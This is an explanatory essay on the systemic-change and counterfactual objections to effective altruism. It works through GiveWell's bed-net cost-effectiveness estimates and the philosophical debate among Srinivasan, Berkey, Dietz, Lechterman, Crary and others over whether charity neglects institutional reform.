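# Systemic-change and counterfactual objections to effective altruism

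## What effective altruists fund and what the two objections claim

Effective altruism is the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. The philosopher Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, illustrates the idea with a spare bottle of water. One person wants it to slick back his hair, and another will die of thirst without it. The thirsty person should clearly get the water, plausibly because it would do far more good there. Effective altruists reason the same way about donations and careers, and they try to quantify how much good each option would do.

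The movement dates from the late 2000s. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two philosophers at Oxford, decided as graduate students to give away most of their future earnings. In 2009 their search for the best use of the money led to Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of MacAskill's 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, traces the movement's thinking to a 1972 paper by Peter Singer. Singer compared a Westerner who buys luxuries instead of giving to the poor with someone who walks past a drowning child to keep his clothes clean. Effective altruists now also fund work on animal welfare and the risk of human extinction, but the argument over systemic change has mostly concerned global health and poverty.

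Few donors can find out for themselves which charity does the most good with a dollar, so charity evaluators estimate this and recommend the best charities. The best-known evaluator, GiveWell, also pools donations and decides which programmes receive them. Its four "Top Charities" provide bed nets against malaria, malaria medicine, vitamin A capsules and small cash payments to parents who have their infants vaccinated. GiveWell's guide to its impact estimates (2021, last updated November 2025) puts the average cost of saving a life through these programmes at between $3,500 and $5,500. A bed net costs about $6. The calculation for one grant shows how GiveWell gets from the cost of a net to the cost of saving a life.

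### From a bed net to a multiple of cash

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys insecticide-treated nets. The money was to pay for delivering 4.4 million nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An earlier grant had already paid for the nets themselves. GiveWell (2026) published its reasoning the following July, and with rounded figures the sum goes like this:

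1. Reaching one child under five costs about $24. That figure includes both the nets and their delivery, whoever pays for each, so the grant gets credit for only part of the campaign: $9.6 million ÷ $24 = 400,000 children.
2. About 24% of those children would have slept under a net anyway. That leaves roughly 300,000 additional children.
3. The nets protect them for about 1.5 years. Malaria kills about 1.1% of young children in Ituri each year, and nets prevent about half of those deaths: 300,000 × 1.5 × 0.011 × 0.5 ≈ 2,500 deaths averted.
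4. $9.6 million ÷ 2,500 ≈ $3,800 for each death averted.

So most of the difference between $6 and several thousand dollars comes from the third step. Even where malaria is severe, most children who receive a net would not have died of it without one.

A cost per death is no help in comparing nets with a programme that raises incomes, so GiveWell converts both into a common unit. In GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024), doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit. A 2024 copy of GiveWell's model for nets gives 116 units to preventing a young child's death from malaria. These "moral weights" are judgements of value, and someone with other values would choose other numbers. GiveWell then asks what the same money would achieve as cash handed to very poor people, which it puts at about 0.003 units per dollar. As cash, $3,800 buys about 11 units. Spent on nets it buys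 116, or roughly ten times as much. (GiveWell's own table has nine; the inputs here are rounded.)

The figure of nine counts only deaths prevented among young children. Including deaths prevented among older people, and the higher incomes that healthier children go on to earn, raises it to about 14. GiveWell then adds 53% for the programme's other benefits and drawbacks, subtracts 25% for factors specific to the charity, and makes small deductions for the grant's effect on other funders. The final estimate is 16 times cash.

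The estimate of 16 is uncertain. GiveWell's range for the malaria death rate alone, from 0.44% to 1.8%, would move it anywhere from 6 to 25. On a methods page updated in September, GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally. It uses them to compare grants and to check each one against a minimum, which has been 6 since May 2026.

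GiveWell changed its "cash" yardstick in November 2025. Until then, the yardstick was the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households with no conditions attached. GiveWell now calculates it from the value of extra consumption to someone living on $2.15 a day, leaving out any wider benefits. Based on new research, GiveWell also estimates that GiveDirectly's programme does three to four times as much good as it previously thought. GiveWell therefore considers a grant at "6 times cash" less than twice as good as giving to GiveDirectly.

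### Marginal, counterfactual and systemic

"Marginal" means concerning the next dollar or the next person, given what everyone else is already doing. Srinivasan remarks that coffee may matter a great deal to you, but after three cups you will not care much about a fourth. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a charity spends $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and then $2 million where malaria is milder, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000.

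GiveWell's own minimum has also fallen. It was 10 times cash in GiveWell's *How we work, #1* (2023) and about 8 times cash at the end of 2024, according to GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl* (2025). It then fell to 6. GiveWell says it may lower the minimum when it expects to have more money to give.

"Counterfactual impact" is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. MacAskill's example, in Srinivasan's retelling, is a doctor who goes to work in a poor country and saves 300 lives over a career. If the doctor had stayed at home, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved most of the same people, so the doctor's counterfactual impact is only the lives that the replacement would not have saved.

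A grant can add much less than it pays for. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets across the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). The main reason is that without the grant, the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering its own nets. With the grant, GiveWell expects it to spend that money only on delivery.

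"Systemic change" means change to laws, institutions, markets or the distribution of power, as opposed to goods and services for individuals. Freiman illustrates the difference with a lake where children keep drowning. A lifeguard rescues a child already in the water, while a fence keeps children out. Providing bed nets is like lifeguarding, while reforming a country's health system, or the trade rules that help to keep it poor, is like building the fence.

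### How much money is involved

In the twelve months to January 2026, GiveWell raised $616 million from more than 35,000 donors, 49% more than the year before. It directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries, 39% of it to malaria, and expects those programmes to save about 86,000 lives. Individuals and family foundations gave $516 million of the money raised, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave the other $100 million. Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. These figures come from GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*.

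Those proportions will not last. On 30 November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had brought their commitment to $4.5 billion over three years: $1 billion for 2026, $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027, and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what GiveWell raised from all donors in 2025. Reid expects much more money for this kind of work in the coming years, and wants to spend early because saving a life costs less now than it will later and because charities need time to grow. Reid acknowledges that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants, but still expects there to be more good opportunities than money to fund them.

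### The six claims

Academic philosophers call the systemic-change objection the institutional critique. The general objection is that effective altruists relieve suffering but leave alone the institutions that cause it. Srinivasan wrote that MacAskill's book does not address the deep sources of global misery, including debt, war, international trade and the exploitation of labour, and that effective altruism "leaves everything just as it is". More recently, in remarks from October 2024, the philosopher Alice Crary (2024) argued that effective altruists neglect the political roots of misery and so fail to stop it from being reproduced. In June, Crary (2026) tied the movement to the assumptions of neoclassical economics. Complaints of this kind conflate four claims, and a person could accept any one of them without the others.

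Claim 1 is that the principles leave out justice or collective duties. For example, if you profit from trade rules that keep another country poor, you may owe its people reform of those rules, even if a donation elsewhere would do more good. Freiman discusses two arguments about what people owe beyond individual giving. Julia Maskivker holds that we have a duty to vote well, which no amount of private giving can fulfill. Alexander Dietz worries that people who each try to do the most good they can alone will fail to coordinate on a joint project that would do more.

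Claim 2 accepts the aim of doing the most good but holds that effective altruists' methods undervalue systemic change. A bed-net campaign can be evaluated using its price, a death rate and an estimated effect. Srinivasan asks for the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Answering her, by contrast, would require estimating the probability of reaching an unrecognisably different world and the value of that world. Crary argues that effective altruists mostly neglect justice movements or dismiss them as "ineffective", although they lack the means to make that judgement. If so, political work may score low only because it is hard to measure.

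Claim 3 is that charity weakens governments or political pressure. A ministry may stop paying for a clinic once a charity runs one nearby, and patients who have the charity's clinic may stop demanding a public one. Randomised trials give a programme to some people or places chosen by lot and compare them with the rest. Clough (2015) argued in *Effective altruism's political blind spot* that these trials often miss such effects on institutions. A trial could then report a success while the people who depend most on the state end up with worse services. Paul Gomberg, whom Freiman quotes, makes the related charge that private giving "promotes political quietism" among donors because it draws their attention away from political and economic questions.

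Claim 4 is that systemic work would do more good per dollar. In a passage that Freiman quotes, Brian Leiter suggests that systemic changes to global capitalism, including massive forced redistribution, would do far more good than the modest gains from charity. Someone who thinks that a campaign for a better health law would do more good per dollar than distributing bed nets is also making this claim, even though their example isn't about capitalism.

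The counterfactual objection applies the movement's own test to its donations. MacAskill tells aspiring doctors to consider who else would take the job, and a sceptic can likewise ask donors whether someone else would have bought the nets.

Claim 5 is that others would have paid anyway. GiveWell uses the term "funging" for when a gift causes another funder to spend less on the same thing. For example, if you give $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full, GiveWell can send $50 of its other money to bed nets, so your gift has in effect bought nets. Governments and international agencies can shift their money in the same way, and GiveWell lowers its estimates to allow for this. The opposite effect, called leverage or crowding in, occurs when a gift causes another funder to spend more on the same thing.

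Claim 6 is that several donors count the same result, or that nobody can credit it to one donor. The Ituri campaign needed one grant for nets and another for delivery. Neither grant would protect anyone without the other, so each could be credited with every life the campaign saves, and adding the two totals would count each life twice. The $276 million grant involves more parties. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell's Top Charities Fund paid for it jointly, the Global Fund is likely to cover most of the delivery, and the Congolese malaria programme will coordinate the campaigns. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths. A $50 donation to the Top Charities Fund could be credited with averting none of them, because the campaigns would almost certainly have gone ahead without it.

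These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a study that bears on one may be silent on the others.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The principles leave out justice or collective duties | Philosophical argument for a duty that the principles cannot accommodate | Argument that the principles allow for the duty, or that no such duty exists |
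| 2. The methods undervalue systemic change | Flaws in the methods that lower the score of political work; grant records with little of it | Grant records in which the same methods lead funders to systemic work |
| 3. Charity weakens governments or political pressure | Experiments and observational studies in which public spending, services or participation fall after aid arrives | Studies of the same kinds that find no change, or a rise |
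| 4. Systemic work would do more good per dollar | Evaluations of advocacy and case histories that beat the best direct aid, with failures included | The same sources, if the failures cancel out the gains |
| 5. Others would have paid anyway | Records and experiments in which other funders step in when a gift does not come | Funding gaps that stay open when a gift does not come |
| 6. Results are counted twice or belong to no one donor | Published claims that add up to more than the total result | A defensible rule for dividing credit whose shares add up to the total |

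## Philosophical arguments: does the systemic-change objection refute the principles?

Effective altruists could have the right principles and still set the wrong priorities. If they aim to do the most good but overlook a promising reform, they have failed by their own standard and should apply it better. Claim 1 is the stronger claim that the standard itself is mistaken or incomplete. Much of the philosophical debate about it responds to Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better*.

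### The argument in premises

Srinivasan calls the movement "profoundly individualistic". Its calculations assume that everyone else will carry on as before, so the world becomes a fixed background against which one person makes small improvements. She never sets her case out in premises, but combined with what she writes about the deep sources of misery it comes to roughly this:

1. Institutions such as trade rules, debt and the exploitation of labour cause much of the misery that effective altruists want to relieve, and they go on producing more of it.
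2. An effective altruist asks what one person can add while everyone else, and every institution, stays the same.
3. Someone who asks only that will pay for relief and leave the institutions alone.
4. An adequate ethics of helping must direct people to change the institutions that cause misery.
5. So effective altruism is not an adequate ethics of helping.

The fourth premise doesn't forbid relief, and Srinivasan herself set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly when she was halfway through MacAskill's book. The third premise is the weak one, and she gives reasons to doubt it. She sees "no principled reason" why effective altruists should think like benevolent capitalists. If an anti-capitalist revolution would do the most good, they ought to support it. They could even earn money to pay for it, as Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx.

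She also retells a calculation that MacAskill made for an Oxford student who was considering a political career. Historically, about one in thirty politically ambitious students on the student's course had become a Member of Parliament. Using cautious estimates of the resources that an average MP controls, MacAskill valued the student's attempt at £8 million, enough to justify choosing politics over her other options. So thinking at the margin can lead a person into politics. Srinivasan doubts that anyone could do the same calculation for a revolutionary. Her doubt may well be justified, but it concerns the method (claim 2) and does not refute the principle.

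### Reform that would work and reform that would not

Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, built a general defence on the same point. In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) argues that no version of the objection is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, Dietz (2019) restates the argument as a dilemma.

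Suppose you are choosing between donating to bed nets and donating to a campaign for a fairer trade rule. If your money would help bring about the reform, the benefits could be large enough to make the campaign the best use of it. In that case an effective altruist should fund the campaign, and the critic has no objection. If your money would not help, perhaps because too few other people support the reform, the critic has to explain why you should spend it on the campaign anyway rather than on bed nets for people who need them.

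In practice you would know only a probability. Suppose, as an invented example, that $3,800 spent on nets prevents one death and that the reform would prevent 10,000. The campaign is the better use of $3,800 if the gift raises its chance of success by more than one in 10,000. A gift that raised the chance by one in 5,000 would prevent two deaths on average, and one that raised it by one in 50,000 would prevent 0.2. Berkey does not say whether real campaigns meet this threshold. He allows that effective altruists may be obliged to give most of their time and money to institutional reform, and insists only that the answer depends on evidence about what would work.

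Effective altruists also cannot dismiss a campaign merely because it will probably fail. He points out that they already fund attempts to prevent human extinction, which have a low chance of success but enormous stakes. He suspects that many of the critics think such work is misguided, and he can find no principle that would rank long-shot political campaigns above both bed nets and long-shot efforts to prevent extinction.

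Some critics think the potential benefits of reform are large enough to settle the matter. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, cites the philosopher Thomas Pogge's estimate that alterable features of global institutions deprive the poor of nearly $1 trillion a year. Private donations from rich countries to developing ones came to $64 billion in 2014. Lechterman adds that good institutions tend to sustain themselves, so a reform could spare many generations from poverty. Effective altruists generally count future people as much as present ones, and he concludes that reform should be their "dominant strategy" even if it is unlikely to succeed. In the invented example, a reform that prevented a million deaths over several generations would lower the required change in probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But a campaign could still change the probability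 by less than that, and the $1 trillion estimate measures the size of the problem without showing how much a gift would change the chance of solving it.

Berkey's defence succeeds partly because the principle he defends commits effective altruists to so little. It could favour either bed nets or revolution, depending on how much good each is estimated to do, so it is hard to refute but gives little guidance without those estimates. A critic who accepts the principle can still argue that effective altruists estimate badly, or that reform does more good per dollar.

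### Reasons to put reform first anyway

To refute the principle itself, a critic needs a reason to choose reform that doesn't depend on how much good the reform will do, and justice is the obvious candidate.

Gabriel (2017), in *Effective Altruism and its Critics*, weighs the charge that the movement is insensitive to justice because it overlooks equality, urgency and rights. For example, a charity might have to choose between raising the incomes of a thousand fairly poor people in a city and using the same money to help a hundred destitute people in remote villages. Even if the total gain is larger in the city, urgency and equality both favour the villagers. An effective altruist can accommodate this by giving more weight to benefits for the worst off. According to Srinivasan, MacAskill says that values such as justice and self-determination could enter the calculation. Rights are harder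 to accommodate, because a right usually rules out an action however much good it would do in total. Yet these considerations mostly bear on whom to help and by what means. None of them favours a campaign that will fail, and urgency, if anything, favours helping people who will otherwise die this year.

Complicity gives the critic a stronger argument. If you have stolen $100 from Anna, you owe it to her and can't give it to Ben on the grounds that he needs it more. Lechterman argues that much of the wealth of rich countries is likewise owed to others, given the violent history of international development and the institutions that still favour the rich. On this view, the holders of such wealth owe it unconditionally, so giving it up is not altruism, and they also owe a reform of the rules that enriched them. This answers Berkey's challenge in one respect, because Anna's claim stands even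 if the money would do more good for Ben.

The argument less clearly favours political reform. Unconditional repayment looks more like GiveDirectly's cash transfers than like lobbying. The duty to change the rules is harder to fulfil than an employer's duty to stop underpaying workers, because nobody can end a trade regime alone. Berkey finds it implausible that our reasons to join an effort stay just as strong as its chance of success falls. Lechterman grants that how much wealth is unjustly held is an open question, though he thinks that very little of what the global rich possess is unambiguously theirs. If he is right, people should pay their debts first and take effective altruists' advice only about what remains. The argument from debt therefore supports claim 1 and limits how much money the principle governs, but it does not show that the money should go to reform.

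A separate worry is that aid puts recipients under donors' power. A kind slaveowner may never interfere with his slaves, yet they are unfree because everything they do depends on his permission. Lechterman sees a milder form of this in aid, since donors decide who gets what and for how long, and recipients cannot vote them out. He cites a survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries in which people in extreme poverty talked less about physical pain than about powerlessness, shame and humiliation. He infers that many would accept a shorter life in exchange for freedom from some kinds of domination. The survey, as he describes it, only weakly supports this. People named what troubled them most, including the arbitrary commands of local authorities, which is different from choosing between a bed net from a foreign donor and no bed net.

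Lechterman also makes an exception for dire emergencies with no acceptable alternative, and malaria in a province like Ituri must come close to being one. Berkey accepts that worries about paternalism may favour cash over other kinds of aid, but argues that global reform takes so long that it would mostly benefit people other than those who are poor now. Respect for people who are poor now therefore cannot require anyone to prioritise global reform.

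Alice Crary rejects the terms of the dilemma. In *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk published by Oxford Public Philosophy, she calls the institutional critique the best known objection and "the least threatening" one. Her deeper objection, in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), concerns what values are. Effective altruists compare outcomes from a neutral standpoint, whereas she holds that only someone with a developed moral sensibility can see what matters in a situation. In her view, the right act responds justly to the circumstances, sometimes by promoting welfare and sometimes by giving people what they are owed. When justice requires the second, she says, the result is morally best, and there is no further scale of "most good" on which it scores lower. If she is right, a critic need not explain why reform should come first when it does less good, because the comparison makes no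 sense.

Crary's example is Animal Charity Evaluators. In 2019 it recommended eight organisations that work on farmed animals. Six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two aimed more at replacing it. The evaluator said it was more confident in its assessments of short-term effects. An effective altruist would see this as a measurement problem and try to fix it, but Crary thinks better measurement would not help, because political movements try to change a society's norms, and nobody can judge such a change without a view about justice.

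Even on Crary's account, a just person considers a campaign's prospects, so a hopeless reform does not automatically take priority over relief. Her charge that effective altruists help perpetuate suffering is also a claim about effects, so it needs ordinary evidence. She accepts that better conditions on farms could hasten the end of factory farming or help prolong it. Her argument about the nature of value draws on a dispute at Oxford after the Second World War, in which Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch opposed the neutral standpoint. Someone who sides with them has grounds to reject effective altruists' principles, and Crary said in a 2024 debate that the movement "should be abandoned". But the grounds Foot and Murdoch provide do not depend on whether charities fund systemic change.

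### Two donors and one reform

Srinivasan's complaint about individualism still needs an answer. McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, finds philosophers' commentaries on the movement "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument". He replies that an individual can choose what to do with his own resources but cannot choose for his community or his state. Knowledge at Wharton, introducing an interview with Berkey, makes a similar point with the example of a battlefield doctor, who should surely treat a wounded soldier instead of just protesting against the war.

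Dietz accepts that individuals decide only for themselves and shows that their separate choices can still go wrong. Suppose two donors can each give to GiveDirectly or to a group that lobbies against immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. Two gifts to the lobbyists would remove the restrictions and lift millions out, but one alone would achieve nothing. Dietz only ranks the outcomes, so the numbers below are illustrative, and they greatly understate the benefit of reform. Each number is the total good the two donors do together.

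| | You fund relief | You fund reform |
|---|---|---|
| **I fund relief** | 6 | 5 |
| **I fund reform** | 5 | 10 |

If we both fund relief, we achieve 6 in total, and either of us would cut that to 5 by switching to reform alone. Each of us is doing the most good possible given what the other is doing, even though we would achieve 10 if we both funded reform. If we were both funding reform, neither of us could do better by switching alone either. The instruction to do the most good you can, given what others do, is therefore consistent with both outcomes and gives us no way to get from the worse one to the better one.

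Being unsure what you will fund can lead me to choose reform. If I think you will fund reform with probability *p*, my expected total is 6 − *p* from relief and 5 + 5*p* from reform. Reform is better once *p* exceeds one in six, so a fairly weak promise from you would be enough to make me choose it. If there is no promise and we both expect everyone to fund relief, the total stays at 6.

Dietz concludes that effective altruism is "incomplete" rather than mistaken. In Dietz's view, each person is obligated to do the most good individually, but the group also has an obligation of its own. Donors can act on it through "team reasoning", in which each works out the best plan for the group and does their part if they expect the others to do theirs. Nobody has to support a hopeless campaign, so the second half of Berkey's dilemma does not defeat this version.

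In *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2019) gives two replies. The first is that critics such as Srinivasan appear to want individuals to act differently, whereas Dietz does not challenge effective altruists' account of individual duties. This is a fair point about what the critics meant, but it does not change what the table shows. The second is that effective altruism is a social movement whose members must already be willing to cooperate and pool resources with others who want to do the most good. The philosophers Donald Regan and Robert Goodin have developed views on which each individual has such a duty, without relying on a group obligation. On these views, two donors who never looked into joint action would have failed in their own duties.

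Both sides therefore ask for more than the best response to what others happen to be doing. They disagree over whether the missing duty belongs to the group or to each member, but a donor would act in much the same way on either view. The objection succeeds only as a correction to a common way of stating the principle, and the movement can accept that correction. Dietz notes that MacAskill was already urging effective altruists in 2017 to ask how "we" can do the most good.

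The correction doesn't favour reform either, because the 10 in the table is an assumption. Dietz calls it a difficult empirical question whether effective altruists are missing such opportunities. Members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million when Dietz wrote, and might have spent it opposing Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016. But Hillary Clinton lost after outspending Trump by about $370 million. The movement's money is now more concentrated. A funder like Coefficient Giving, which can commit billions of dollars, in effect makes the choices of many small donors at once. It can therefore reach the better outcome without persuading each of them, but it can't choose for voters or legislators. Broi (2019) thinks Dietz's version of the objection is less promising than it seems and directs the objection at effective altruists' methods instead.

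### Donors in politics

Donors who do agree to fund reform face an objection about democracy. Lechterman compares using wealth to win a political argument to shouting down opponents at a town meeting. Neither wealth nor a loud voice makes an opinion more credible. He says people who use their wealth this way treat their opponents as obstacles when they should be reasoning with them as equals.

He illustrates this with American schools. From the late 1990s, the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations promoted more choice, competition and performance-based evaluation in public education. They funded advocacy groups, helped to elect sympathetic officials and made conditional grants to schools short of cash. Surveys found that ordinary Americans were much less likely than the wealthy to support market-oriented reforms, but opponents had no comparable money or organisation. The problem can be worse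 when donors fund reforms abroad, because the people who would live with a reform may have almost no way to challenge the foreigners paying for it.

Lechterman offers three ways to reduce the problem, none of which he finds completely satisfying. Donors could run aid programmes as temporary demonstrations and hand them over to local authorities if the public approves. They could pay for poor people to organise and speak for themselves, although outside money can damage a movement's legitimacy and local elites can capture it. Or they could restrict their advocacy to opposing other powerful interests, such as tobacco companies that market cigarettes in developing countries.

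The last option covers more of the critics' agenda than it may seem to. Farmers in poor countries have no vote on rich countries' agricultural subsidies, and would-be migrants have no vote on the immigration laws that keep them out. The people with the most at stake in those debates have no formal voice, so a donor who pays for their case to be heard may make influence less unequal. That is much harder to say of a foreign donor who campaigns to rewrite a poor country's health law against the wishes of its voters.

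## Arguments about method: are the estimates biased against systemic change?

A critic can agree that donors should do the most good but object to how effective altruists work out which options do the most. Their usual methods might miss a reform that would prevent more deaths per dollar than bed nets do.

### Diminishing returns

Effective altruists often compare causes by scale (how much harm a problem does), neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and tractability (how easily more money could reduce it). Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. Donors tend to fund the best opportunities first, so later dollars buy less. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, compared this to picking up gold nuggets from the ground before digging. In 2016 he said that mass vaccination had probably been the best thing to fund 15 or 20 years earlier, but that the Gates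 Foundation had since paid for much of it.

Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that work on some reforms has increasing returns. Lobbying legislators, for example, achieves little until a majority supports the bill, and then it achieves a great deal.

Suppose a campaign for a better health law would succeed if it spent at least $10 million and fail otherwise, and the law would prevent 10,000 deaths. At $3,800 per death prevented, $10 million spent on nets would prevent about 2,600, so the campaign is nearly four times as good. But an evaluator who estimates the effect of the next $1,000 would find that it prevents no deaths, whether the campaign has raised nothing or $9 million. The $1,000 that completes the $10 million would prevent all 10,000 deaths, and the $1,000 after that would prevent none. Neither figure helps anyone decide whether to fund the campaign. The useful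 comparison is between $10 million for the campaign and $10 million for nets.

In *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"* (2019), Broi suggests ranking causes by the good that one more large sum would do, rather than one more dollar, and trying sums of different sizes. Donors might also have to behave differently. If returns always diminish, they can spend money as it comes in and need to coordinate only enough to avoid overfunding the same thing. But a donor with $6 million for the health law would have to save up or find partners.

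Freiman proposes finding partners through a "dominant assurance contract". Each donor pledges $5,000, and the organisers collect the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If pledges fall short, donors keep their $5,000 and receive a $200 bonus, so even donors who expect the drive to fail have a reason to sign. If the drive ended one pledge short of the 2,000 it needed, the organisers would owe almost $400,000 in bonuses, enough to prevent about 100 deaths with nets. That seems worth risking for a good chance of preventing 10,000. The harder problem is that the contract has to name a target, and nobody knows exactly how much a real campaign needs.

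Broi concedes that donors' ignorance of the threshold matters. Without knowing it, they have to go by how much each dollar raises the chance of success, and that chance can rise smoothly with spending even though the law either passes or doesn't. The table shows how many deaths $1,000 would prevent on average, as estimated before the campaign begins. The same amount spent on bed nets prevents about 0.26 deaths.

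| What donors know about the amount needed | The first $1,000 | The $1,000 that brings the total to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $10 million | 0 | 10,000 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from $8 million to $12 million | 0 | 2.5 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere up to $20 million | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, donors who relied on an ordinary estimate for the next $1,000 would correctly fund the campaign from the start. If the amount needed could be anything up to $100 million, each $1,000 would prevent only 0.1 deaths, and the estimate would correctly favor nets. If small amounts are more likely to be enough than large ones, the first dollars add the most and returns diminish as usual. So the estimate misleads donors only when they have good reason to think that small sums have no realistic chance of success but large ones do.

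Increasing returns may be uncommon. Broi does not count well-funded election campaigns as a case, because one more donor would probably raise the chance of winning a little and several donors would raise it roughly in proportion. He finds it hard to name an uncontroversial example, and he told effective altruists that he did not find the objection "convincing as it stands".

### Work that the usual method cannot measure

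Oppressive customs may be better examples. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, discuss footbinding, which lasted a thousand years in China and then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Female genital mutilation persists for a similar reason. Where men refuse to marry uncut women, and women have no prospects outside marriage, a family that abandons the practice alone may leave its daughter worse off. Once enough families abandon it, the others can safely do the same. A charity that persuaded the first few families would have no benefit to report, and might even have done harm, although the later change could not have happened without those families.

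Côté and Steuwer call the usual way of evaluating charities "myopic marginalism". Evaluators work out how much good past donations did per dollar and expect the next dollar to do about as well. This description is too simple for GiveWell, which based its estimate for Ituri on local death rates and net use. But GiveWell's calculation does assume that half the money would protect about half as many children, which is reasonable for nets but would be badly wrong for a custom near its tipping point.

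Costs can be estimated even when a project achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold. A half-built water treatment plant cleans no water, but engineers can say what the whole plant will cost. Nobody can do the same for ending a custom. Reformers in China couldn't learn from another country how many families had to stop footbinding, because only China practised it. Even a good estimate of the threshold for ending genital mutilation in Eritrea might be wrong for Afghanistan.

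If a test recognises nearly every good health programme but misses nearly every good campaign, a low score is only weak evidence that a campaign is bad. But it is no evidence that the campaign is good. Côté and Steuwer themselves cite research suggesting that up to 75% of tested social programmes had no measurable benefit, and there is no obvious reason to expect untested campaigns to do better.

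A cautious donor might therefore stick to nets, where the evidence is strong. Côté and Steuwer agree that this is reasonable but deny that it is required. People can rationally differ in how much they dislike uncertainty, so effective altruists cannot say that a donor who takes more risk is mistaken. And if every donor always chooses the safer option, the money will go to health and income, and never to ending practices that deprive people of their liberty. Direct aid also has risks, since it may weaken governments.

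Côté and Steuwer conclude that a donor may support either GiveWell's charities or a group such as Girls Not Brides, which works against child marriage, but they would still not recommend a wealthy university. This is a modest victory for critics, since it makes systemic work permissible but not a priority. Donors would also have to judge which campaigns are any good. Côté and Steuwer suggest looking for clear goals, a record of meeting them and a plausible route to change. They mention laboratory work in which publishing opinion polls and rewarding the first people to break with a custom helped speed up change.

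### Reforms in the middle

Dislike of uncertainty can't fully explain what effective altruists fund, because they also fund attempts to prevent human extinction, which are unlikely to succeed. Gabriel and McElwee (2019), in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, contrast these attempts with the movement's work on poverty, where it favours "low-value/high-confidence" programmes. They think it quite likely that some poverty reforms of medium value and medium confidence would be better choices.

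An invented example shows why the pattern is odd. A health programme has a 90% chance of preventing 100 deaths, a reform has a 20% chance of preventing 1,000, and an extinction project has a one in a million chance of saving 8 billion people. On average they save 90, 200 and 8,000 lives. Someone who insists on good odds would choose the health programme, and someone who follows the averages would choose the extinction project. Neither attitude explains why a movement would fund both and pass over the reform.

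Gabriel and McElwee attribute this to a preference for political neutrality, which they find understandable but misguided. Effective altruists could reply that nothing in their reasoning excludes a 20% chance of a large gain. *Does effective altruism neglect systemic change?* (2016), a reply from within the movement, presents proven health programmes as a baseline for judging more speculative work. A reform should then win whenever its expected benefit beats the baseline, and Berkey's dilemma treats reform the same way. The reply is sound in principle, but someone has to estimate the 20%, and for a reform that estimate will come from judgement because a trial is unlikely. A funder who distrusts such judgements will keep choosing health programmes, even while sincerely welcoming reform. Finding out whether better reforms exist requires estimates for actual campaigns.

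### What counts as evidence

Timothy Syme thinks that effective altruists undervalue the evidence needed to compare charity with political action. He developed a socialist version of the objection in a 2019 article, without trying to prove the socialist analysis behind it, and then discussed the article online with effective altruists in *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*. He calls his criticism "primarily epistemic". Whether bed nets do more good than a political movement depends partly on what causes poverty and how societies change. Experiments cannot settle that, so people have to interpret history, political economy and the experience of earlier movements. Syme argues that defenders of charity rely on such interpretations too, often without noticing. Someone who buys nets and ignores politics has in effect judged that political action is unlikely to do more good.

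Greaves (2020), a philosopher then directing Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, similarly told effective altruist students that evidence "can only go so far". So some in the movement share this starting point but disagree with Syme about what to do next.

Effective altruists complain that critics of capitalism rarely say what a donor should fund or how anyone would know that it had worked. Syme answers that an academic field, social movement studies, investigates how collective efforts succeed and fail. One reader asked for two papers that showed the field at its best. Syme called the request a "faux-smart heuristic" and, half joking, recommended Marx's *Capital* and Lenin's book on imperialism. Someone else suggested a paper on why economic models explain protest badly and a study of an alliance of American cotton farmers in the 1880s. A sceptic skimmed the study and found little in it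 that would help anyone choose what to do.

The exchange supports Syme on one point, because a critic who can cite a research literature is offering more than a vague complaint about capitalism. But Syme never named a campaign and estimated its chance of success, which a donor would need. An early draft of the article did include a rough calculation, which was removed after review. He says the result depends on how much one person can contribute to a revolution, how likely socialism is to come about and work, and how much better it would be.

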